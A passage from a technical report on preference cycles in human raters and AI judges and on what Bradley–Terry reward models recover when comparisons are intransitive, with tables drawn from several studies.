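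A cycle can also come from weighing every attribute carefully. Tversky considers a person who compares two options one attribute at a time. She chooses the first option when

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₖ(dₖ) > 0,

where dᵢ is the first option's advantage on attribute i, which may be negative, and φᵢ gives the weight of an advantage of that size. Ignoring small differences is an extreme case. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, such preferences are always transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling an advantage always doubles its weight. If a rater gives a large factual error more than twice the weight of one half its size, some possible set of outputs will therefore produce a cycle.

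Tversky also suggested that people are more likely to compare attribute by attribute when they see the options' attributes side by side, and to judge each option as a whole when they see them one at a time. If that is true of texts, asking raters to compare outputs could cause some cycles, which can't occur when each output gets a separate score.

### Consistent raters who disagree

The simplest cycle among raters with firm rankings is the Condorcet paradox, in which three raters rank three outputs as follows:

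| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1. These are the same numbers as for the professor's three teaching days, but with three people instead of three days.

Consistent raters can't produce a stronger cycle of three than this. Since the three win probabilities can't add to more than 2, at least one of them must be two-thirds or less. If there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, as an earlier section showed. So if more than two-thirds of consistent raters agree on every pair, there can be no cycle of any length.

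How often the paradox occurs depends on how similar the raters' preferences are. If three raters each choose one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. As the number of such raters grows, the figure approaches 8.8 percent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) instead considers every way of dividing a population among the six rankings, and finds a cycle in about 6 percent of cases.

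### Why more outputs make a cycle likely

Liu and colleagues studied the case where a language model can give many responses to the same prompt. They show that, if no pair of responses has a tied vote, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. This holds for any way of assigning scores, including Bradley–Terry. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

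For the proof, Liu and colleagues assume that raters form their rankings according to the Luce model, in which every output has a positive weight. A rater picks each output as her first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. All raters use the same weights and choose independently. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture.

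Suppose there are n outputs and at least three raters, and the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. Then the chance of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as outputs are added.

We can see why in the case of three raters and equal weights. We can divide the n outputs into separate groups of three. A rater's rankings of different groups are independent, so each group has its own 1-in-18 chance of a cycle, and the chance that no group has one is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of avoiding cycles altogether is even lower, since a cycle can also include outputs from different groups.

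A cycle anywhere is enough to rule out a score that agrees with every majority. It doesn't rule out a clear best output, because the cycle may involve only outputs that lose to the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of a Condorcet winner separately. With m raters, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With three raters this is 1/√n, so four times as many outputs roughly halve the chance once n is large. With five raters it is n^(−2/3), and with an even number it is 1/n.

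This decline is much slower than the exponential one. Three raters with random rankings produce a Condorcet winner 94 percent of the time among three outputs and 73 percent of the time among eight. Eight outputs contain 56 triples, about three of which are cyclic on average. Under these assumptions, a developer who samples eight answers can therefore expect some cycles but will usually still have a Condorcet winner.

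The theorem also covers only cycles that arise because the panel is a small random sample of possible raters. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers one output to another is the first output's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so the underlying win probabilities contain no cycles. If one output has twice the weight of another, a majority of a three-rater panel prefers it 74 percent of the time, but a majority of a 101-rater panel does so more than 99.9 percent of the time.

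For a fixed set of outputs with unequal weights, enough raters would therefore almost certainly remove every cycle. The theorem instead assumes a panel of fixed size and a growing number of outputs. Since the weights must stay within fixed limits, more and more outputs have nearly equal weights. Cycles among these outputs are mostly harmless, unlike the cycles in the Condorcet paradox, which polling more of the same population won't remove.

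### Cycles in elections and ratings

Real voters don't rank candidates at random, so cycles are rarer in most elections. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, counted the cyclic triples in seven elections and in a set of joke ratings. The table lists their counts and adds the number of possible triples in each dataset.

| Data | Options | Cyclic triples | Share of all triples |
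|---|---|---|---|
| Election A5 | 16 | 5 of 560 | 0.9% |
| Election A9 | 12 | 3 of 220 | 1.4% |
| Election A17 | 13 | 18 of 286 | 6.3% |
| Election A48 | 10 | 0 of 120 | 0% |
| Election A81 | 11 | 3 of 165 | 1.8% |
| County Meath | 10 | 0 of 120 | 0% |
| Dublin West | 13 | 0 of 286 | 0% |
| Jokes | 100 | 90 of 161,700 | 0.06% |

Across the seven elections, 1.7 percent of triples were cyclic, compared with the 8.8 percent we would expect from a large electorate with random rankings. Election A17 came fairly close to 8.8 percent, so shared opinions don't always prevent cycles.

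Three of the elections had no cycles, so each had a Condorcet winner unless there was a tie for first place. The other four may have had one too, since the counts don't show whether the cycles involved the leading candidates or only minor ones. Without ties, an election lacks a Condorcet winner only if there is a cycle among the leading candidates, so elections without a Condorcet winner can't be more common than elections with a cycle.

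The jokes show that a single cycle may matter little. With 100 jokes, the theorem leads us to expect a cycle, and there are 90 cyclic triples, so no score can agree with the majority on every pair. But more than 99.9 percent of triples are consistent, and a score could agree with the majority on nearly all pairs. In principle, reversing one pair of jokes with 90 others between them in the ranking could create all 90 cyclic triples.

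Makhijani and Ugander converted rankings and ratings into pairwise comparisons, which automatically makes each person's preferences transitive. Any cycles in these data therefore come from disagreement between people. When raters compare outputs directly, a single rater's choices could also form a cycle.

### What language-model data can and can't tell us

It is hard to find measurements of how often human judgements of language-model outputs form cycles, and most preference datasets compare too few pairs per prompt to provide them. A cycle requires at least three answers, so it cannot occur when raters compare only two answers to each prompt. With three answers, raters must compare all three pairs. Checking every triple among eight answers requires comparing all 28 pairs, with several judgements per pair to separate real cycles from noise.

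Even a very large dataset may not show whether human preferences are transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. This averages a little over four comparisons per question, which could include some complete triples. But the paper tested transitivity only for AI judges, and most of its human preferences could not have revealed a cycle.

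At least 95 percent of the pairs come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. Its compilers mostly inferred that readers preferred comment A to comment B if A had a higher score despite being posted later, rather than asking anyone to compare the two. Preferences inferred this way are always transitive, because if A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C. A cycle rate of zero would therefore reflect only how the compilers built the dataset.

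A cycle in the combined verdicts of several raters could come from mistakes, or from raters who each have a stable ranking but disagree with each other. To tell which, a study would need the same raters to compare every pair among several answers to one prompt, and to repeat at least some of the comparisons.

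## How consistent are AI judges?

An AI judge can compare every pair of outputs in a set, in both orders and many times, so its cycles are much easier to measure than those of human raters. Published rates of inconsistency still range from under 1 percent to over 80 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count. Some count only cycles, some also count ties that aren't transitive, and one group counts every output involved in either.

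### Violations on single prompts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers from 20 language models to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied requests such as information searches and coding problems. The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer's label, and averaged the four results. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

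They then took three models at a time and checked the verdicts on each prompt for violations of transitivity. These include cycles and inconsistent ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Without the tie band, only an average of exactly 0.5 counts as a tie. That almost never happens, so nearly all the remaining violations are strict cycles.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
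|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| First far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| First two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Both judges therefore produced strict cycles on less than 3 percent of prompts, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Most of the violations of transitivity involved ties. As with Luce's cups of coffee, there may still be a best output despite these violations, but a knockout that breaks ties at random could eliminate it.

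GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were about equally good, but GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Answers sampled from a single model are usually about equally good too, so the bottom row is probably the best guide to choosing among them.

### Position bias

Many AI judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Suppose a judge always picks the answer shown first. If we show it A then B, B then C, and C then A, its verdicts form a cycle. If we always show the outputs in alphabetical order, the same judge gives a transitive ranking, A, B, C, without considering quality. If we choose the order at random, its verdicts are random too. If we show each pair in both orders and average the results, every pair ties.

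GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to the last case. When Xu and colleagues swapped the answers, it changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs for more than 96 percent of prompts. Its averaged preferences clustered around 0.5, which explains the many violations involving ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that the few strict cycles come from other biases that swapping doesn't remove, such as a preference for longer answers. A preference for length is transitive, so a low cycle rate is weak evidence of good judgement.

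The results for GPT-4-Turbo on three closely matched models also point to position bias. On 217 of the 805 prompts, it kept the same preference on all three pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Only one of these prompts had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Strict cycles occurred on one of the 217 prompts and 22 of the 588. Close calls could explain part of this difference, because a judge that finds two answers almost equal is more likely to change its verdict after a swap and to contradict itself across pairs.

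Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause and that the judge's own criteria can also be cyclic. One violation in 217 prompts is weak evidence for that. When they gave the judge a checklist of criteria and asked it to reason before answering, it produced five violations in 268 stable prompts, which is still few.

Showing the judge both orders, rather than one chosen at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44 percent, with the smallest reduction for closely matched models. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because cancelling the position bias left so many ties.

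Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. On the closely matched models, a checklist alone reduced the number of prompts with a violation from 68 to 64. Asking for reasoning before the verdict made the judge less sensitive to position, and the number of stable prompts rose from 217 to 301. But the number of prompts with a violation also rose, from 68 to 153, and from 23 to 47 without the tie band. This may be because a model that has written out an argument usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Each call then works like a single vote, and four votes can easily split two against two.

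### From single prompts to whole models

When Xu and colleagues averaged the win probabilities over all 805 prompts, they found no strict cycle among the 20 models. When they used only one call per pair, in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over prompts can therefore give a consistent ranking of models even if the judge is sometimes inconsistent on individual prompts, but it doesn't help a system that has to choose between answers to one prompt.

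Even without cycles, the ranking depended on which model served as the baseline. AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed baseline and ranks the models by their win rates against it. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, and on average only 61 percent of the models had the same position in any two rankings.

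Under strong stochastic transitivity, changing the baseline can't change the order of the models, apart from ties. If A wins at least half its comparisons with B, then A does at least as well as B against every other opponent. The judge's win rates broke this condition while still giving a majority ranking. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half their comparisons with the other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o beat it only 68 percent of the time. The two therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus. Differences this small can reorder models of similar quality.

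A developer who compares each sampled answer with one reference answer faces the same problem. The method needs only one comparison per answer, but a different reference might lead to a different choice.

Xu and colleagues instead ran a round-robin, in which every model meets every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Rank correlations rose in every comparison, and we can convert them into the number of pairs of models, out of 190, that the judge and the human voters ordered differently:

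| | Fixed baseline | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 35 | 30 |
| Correction for length | 17 | 13 |

The round-robin put four or five more pairs in the same order as humans did. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers fixed 17 or 18 pairs, even though that preference needn't cause any cycles.

A Swiss-style tournament agreed with human voters nearly as well as comparing every pair of models, and it needed fewer comparisons. Each new model is compared first with a random opponent, then repeatedly with the remaining opponent whose current score is closest to its own. The number of opponents is about the base-two logarithm of the number of models already ranked. Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 pairings instead of 190, with each pairing covering all the prompts.

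### Three newer judges

Jahan and colleagues tested three newer judges on long answers to questions. They asked each judge about each pair three times and used the majority verdict.

| Judge | Cycle rate | Agreement with human preferences | Change in agreement after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 points |

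The judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to position, which fits the results for GPT-4-Turbo, but three judges are too few to establish a pattern. The change in agreement is a crude measure of position bias, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions can cancel out. Gemini had more than three times GPT-4o's cycle rate but agreed with people almost as often, so consistency did not predict accuracy well here.

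The cycle rates are hard to compare with others because they may not be shares of all triples. If a judge prefers B to both A and C, no verdict on A and C could complete a cycle, and Jahan and colleagues class such triples as "not testable". Suppose they left out every triple in which the first two verdicts ruled out a cycle, and the comparisons came in random order. A transitive triple would then count only one time in three, when the middle-ranked output appeared in both of the first two comparisons. On these assumptions, the rates would be about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent of all triples.

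These judges are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so a current judge could have quite different rates.

### The coefficient of consistency

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced a standard measure of a judge's consistency in 1940. It assumes a tournament, so there are no ties. With T for the number of cyclic triples and Tₘₐₓ for the largest number possible with that many outputs, the coefficient of consistency is

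ζ = 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ.

A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a formula for T that uses only the number of wins wᵢ of each output:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of triples. In a transitive triple, exactly one output beats the other two, so we can count the transitive triples by counting the pairs of outputs that each output beats. Subtracting this count from the number of triples leaves the cyclic ones. The maximum number of cyclic triples, Tₘₐₓ, is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. With eight outputs, at most 20 of the 56 triples can be cyclic.

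The inconsistency rate r is the share of all triples that are cyclic. The paper's formula for r divides by the number of pairs, but this is apparently a misprint, since its next formula works only with triples. For a large set, ζ is approximately 1 − 4r, but for a small set it is higher than this. A judge that decides each pair by coin toss has an expected r of 1/4 whatever the size of the set, but its expected ζ is 0.5 with four outputs, 0.3 with eight and 0.09 with 30. A ζ of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for four outputs but well above chance for 30.

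The coefficient also ignores where the cycles are. The table shows two tournaments with four outputs and two with eight.

| Verdicts | Cyclic triples | ζ | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C and D, which form a cycle | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | A |
| A, B and C form a cycle, and all beat D | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | None |
| A beats seven others, each of which beats three of the other six | 14 of 56 | 0.3 | A |
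| The top three form a cycle, and everything else follows a ranking | 1 of 56 | 0.95 | None |

For choosing one output, checking whether any output has won all its comparisons is more useful than calculating the coefficient. A developer who trusted only judges with a high coefficient would reject the third tournament, which has an obvious winner, and accept the fourth, which has none. The coefficient is better suited to assessing a full ranking, because any ranking must contradict at least one verdict in every cycle.

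### Consistency within a run and stability across runs

A judge's verdicts can also be consistent within each run but differ between runs. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate this with a method that picks a random ranking and answers every comparison from it. Within each run ζ is 1, but the rankings from different runs are unrelated. Conversely, a judge that always repeats the same cyclic verdicts has a low ζ, but a fixed procedure will turn those verdicts into the same ranking each time.

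One study tested three small open-weight models on deciding which households experiencing homelessness should get housing first and which emergency patients should be seen first. The models were versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters. To measure stability, the study compared the rankings from two independent runs using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Each full run compared a random 40 percent of the pairs.

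Llama had the highest ζ on all four data sets, three on housing and one on emergency care. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four but the lowest ζ on three. A developer would therefore choose Llama if they checked only ζ, but Qwen if they checked only ranking stability.

The stability measure depends on the number of comparisons as well as on the judge. In a simulation with 30 items and Bradley–Terry verdicts, increasing the share of pairs used in the runs from a fifth to all of them raised τ from about 0.55 to 1, while the estimated ζ stayed near 0.86. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every pair in a small sample first. If ζ is high but the rankings are unstable, more comparisons should help, but they argue that extra data won't fix the problem if ζ is low.

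That last claim is too strong if the extra data includes repeated judgements. If the cycles arise because the judge gives different answers to the same comparison, taking the majority of several calls may remove them, but comparing more pairs once each wouldn't.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the inconsistency rate stayed roughly constant as they increased the number of cases, whereas it fell towards zero in their Bradley–Terry simulations. They take this as evidence that AI judges don't behave like the Bradley–Terry model. But the difference could come entirely from how they chose the items. They drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and random subsets have, on average, the same inconsistency rate as the full set, whatever produced the verdicts. In the simulations, each added item extended the range of quality, so a growing share of the comparisons were easy.

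### Do ambiguous comparisons cause the cycles?

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame AI judges' inconsistency on their training data. Many such data sets contain a stronger model's verdicts, including some on pairs with no clear winner. A judge trained on them could learn the stronger model's contradictions.

To test this, they had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models in both orders, and treated a pair as a tie if the verdict changed. They looked for groups of outputs in which a chain of wins and ties leads from each output to every other. Within each group, they ranked the outputs by number of wins and discarded verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80 percent of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full data, on the filtered data, and on a random 80 percent.

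They measure inconsistency as the share of outputs that belong to such a group, excluding groups in which every pair ties. Qwen2.5-Max scored 68 percent, but this measure can also count outputs that are not in a cycle. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three outputs count as inconsistent, although A loses to nothing. The unanimous panel of five raters from earlier would score 100 percent on its three outputs.

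| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Outputs in an inconsistent group |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 81.5% |
| All verdicts | 59.9% |
| Random 80% | 60.1% |
| Filtered 80% | 46.7% |

The figures are averages over five sets of prompts. The random sample serves as a control, showing that having less data didn't cause the improvement. In the published version, *ELSPR* (2026), Yu and colleagues also checked the discarded pairs with human annotators. The annotators agreed with one another on 34.4 percent of the discarded data and 52.6 percent of the rest. The model agreed with the annotators on 51.2 percent of the discarded data and 80.6 percent of the rest.

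This is good evidence that contradictory verdicts tend to involve pairs that people also find hard to judge, and that a judge trained on fewer contradictions produces fewer of its own. It doesn't show how the stronger model became inconsistent, since the experiment changed only the smaller model's training. Accuracy improved only slightly as consistency increased, with average agreement with human preferences rising from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

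Yu and colleagues suggest two ways in which a pair can be ambiguous. The answers may be so similar that the judge can't reliably tell them apart, or they may be good in different ways. Suppose a judge considers rigour, vividness and richness of detail, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three:

| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | C | B |
| Middle | B | A | C |
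| Worst | C | B | A |

If a judge prefers whichever output wins on more criteria, its preferences can form a cycle. For example, A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. This is the Condorcet paradox with criteria in place of voters. It can happen even when the judge is certain about every criterion, so removing near-ties wouldn't prevent it.

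### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a single model can behave like a group of voters, answering each call from one of several consistent orderings. A cycle then appears only when we pool the calls. If so, making more calls may not remove the cycle, just as polling more people doesn't remove a Condorcet paradox.

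They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. They varied the wording, showed both orders and gave the options random letters as labels. They then tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the answers:

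1. Sort the items by Borda score. For each triple, measure how far the win probability of the first over the third falls below the larger of the other two. Strong stochastic transitivity allows no shortfall.
2. Fit a curve that predicts each win probability from the difference between the two Borda scores. The curve can have any shape as long as it never decreases.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and see how often their average shortfall is as large as the real one.

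The real shortfall was too large in nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither changes in wording nor changes in order can fully explain it.

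The test targets score models with independent noise, such as Bradley–Terry and the standard Thurstone model. As Chawla and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out correlated errors. It also doesn't rule out a judge with one stable set of values who finds some pairs harder to compare, like the child with the bicycles and the pony. The test uses Borda scores to approximate the true scores, which works best when the true scores are close together.

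Their alternative is a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings. The model uses ordering k with probability πₖ, and within that ordering it tosses a coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the scores sₖ:

P(A ≻ B) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) F(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B))],

where F is the logistic function. They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. A star marks fits that did not converge well.

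| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The values near 5 are uncertain because the method recovered up to four orderings well in simulations but did worse with five. To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

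The two Gemma models are a problem for this explanation. Each needed only one ordering on three of the four tasks, yet the test rejected a single ordering with simple noise on those tasks too. Something else must be causing those violations, possibly correlated errors or differences in how hard the pairs are to compare.

Even when a mixture fits well, its orderings may not represent distinct sets of values. On moral dilemmas, they sometimes look like values. The same method split human answers into a 59 percent component that mostly protects children and pregnant women, a 26 percent component that protects people of high status, and a smaller third one. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the 59 percent component. But DeepSeek-R1 14B needed three orderings for city populations, where there is a right answer. These seem to reflect errors about Denver more than differences of opinion, since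 two of them placed Denver third among the 50 cities and the main one placed it 41st, although it is the 19th-largest city in the United States.

A mixture of consistent orderings may explain some judges' cycles, but it can't produce every pattern of win probabilities. It couldn't explain most of Wasson and colleagues' results on moral violations, because the models were often inconsistent in ways that no panel of consistent judges could be.

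## What does a fitted score choose when its assumptions are false?

Human raters disagree and AI judges contradict themselves, so real comparisons rarely match a single set of scores. Developers usually fit one anyway. The method gives every output a score, but the scores alone don't show how badly they fit the comparisons.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model is typically a language model that developers have adapted to read a prompt and an output and return a number. To train it, they adjust it until its total loss over a set of comparisons is as small as possible. If output W beat output L, the usual loss for that comparison is the logistic loss,

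log(1 + e^(−(s(W) − s(L)))),

where s is the score. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if W scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if L does. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the verdict, so minimising the total loss finds the Bradley–Terry scores that make the data most likely.

A reward model computes scores from text, so adjusting the score of one output also changes the scores of others. We first ignore this complication by giving each output a separate score that can take any value. We also assume that we know every win probability exactly.

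### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

If the scores are free and every pair counts equally, the fitted scores rank the outputs by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. At the minimum, a small change to s(A) leaves the total loss unchanged. Each opponent B contributes F(s(A) − s(B)) − P(A ≻ B) to the slope, where F is the logistic function. This is the fitted win probability minus the real one. The contributions must add up to zero, so A's average fitted win probability equals its real average, which is its Borda score.
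2. Suppose s(A) is greater than s(B). Then A has a higher fitted win probability than B against every third output, and a fitted win probability above one half against B itself. A's fitted average is therefore higher than B's, and by step 1 so is its Borda score. If the two scores are equal, so are the averages.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. The proof needs the logistic curve, but it doesn't need Zermelo's assumption that the Bradley–Terry model is true. With Thurstone's normal curve, each term in step 1 has an extra weight, and the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

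Of the five raters from the start of this report, three rank the outputs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B therefore has a higher Borda score than A, 0.7 to 0.6. If we set A's fitted score to zero, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24.

| Pair | Share of raters | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. A's fitted win probability is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C, so its average is still 60 percent. In effect, the fit ranks B above A because B beats C more easily. This inference would be sound under strong stochastic transitivity, but these raters' preferences violate that condition.

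When the majority ranks three outputs in the order A, B, C, the fit puts B first exactly when B's margin over C exceeds A's margin over C plus twice A's margin over B. In the five-rater example, B's margin over C is 0.5 and the other side adds up to 0.3, so B comes first. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia) drew win probabilities at random from those that give this majority ranking, and the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted the ranking in 16.6 percent of cases. With equally frequent pairs, the Borda theorem gives a rate of exactly one in six. In half of these cases the fit only swaps B and C, so it returns the wrong winner in one case in twelve. Real raters don't have random win probabilities, but the five-rater example is clearly not a rare exception.

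Training can greatly amplify a small difference in scores. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of RLHF, an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βs), where s is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If a model originally produced A and B equally often and β is 10, the trained model produces B about 21 times as often as A.

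### Majority labels

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and train only on the majority verdict. Borda scores computed from these verdicts rank the outputs in the same order as Copeland scores, so the fitted scores do too. In the example, A comes first, as a Condorcet winner always does under this method.

The sizes of the scores are no longer meaningful, though, because A wins all its comparisons and so its best-fitting score is infinite. Noothigattu and colleagues show that when the comparisons link all the outputs, a finite best fit exists only if a chain of recorded wins leads from every output to every other. The raw judgements meet this condition, because B beats C, two raters prefer C to A, and A beats B.

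The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large scores, such as λ/2 times the sum of their squares. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the equation in step 1 to this case, and the scores still rank outputs by average win probability. With majority labels, the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1.76 when λ = 0.1 and both 3.39 when λ = 0.01. The penalty determines the size of these gaps, and A's 3–2 win over B produces the same gap as B's 5–0 win over C.

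Majority labels also require several judgements of the same pair. If a different rater judges each pair once, there is no majority to take.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

If C is removed from the set, the fit puts A first instead of B. Adding copies of an output can also change the winner. In the table, copies of the same output tie with each other.

| Outputs compared | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | First |
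|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A, B, three copies of C | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| Four copies of A, B, C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
| A, four copies of B, C | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |

B comes first exactly when more than a fifth of the outputs are copies of C. If a language model samples eight answers, two copies of C are enough. Extra copies of B hurt B, because it only ties with them but always beats C.

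The winner can change even if the outputs and their win probabilities stay the same, because the error on a pair counts more towards the total loss when raters compare that pair more often. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores of A and B are equal. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first.

New results for one pair can also change the order of another pair. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B has lost to C once. As B's wins over C increase from one to ten, B's fitted score passes A's at about the fourth win, although A's results stay the same.

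Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general account of what the fit finds. If p is the real win probability for a pair and q the fitted one, the mismatch is their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The fitted scores minimise the average mismatch, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If a Bradley–Terry model is true, the fit recovers its win probabilities for the pairs that raters compared. Otherwise it finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, and which model is closest depends on which pairs were collected and how often.

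More data doesn't remove the error caused by a model's false assumptions. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one set of judgements that followed a Bradley–Terry model and another that didn't, but for which that same model was the closest fit. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same values in both cases. The average error in win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the judgements followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

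One way of collecting data guarantees a Bradley–Terry model. For each prompt, the developer draws the preferred output from one source and the rejected output independently from another. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The scores can fit such data perfectly yet show only which source an output probably came from, not how much people like it. The guarantee does not hold if, for example, the developer makes each preferred output by editing the rejected one.

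Pukdee and colleagues tested how the choice of training data affects accuracy on new pairs. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following answers. They also measured connectivity, which is high if any two scoring functions that nearly agree on the training pairs must also nearly agree on the test pairs.

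| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused data sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. Four data sets are too few to establish a general relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test pairs came from it. But a developer could calculate connectivity before paying for more comparisons.

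### Near-duplicate outputs

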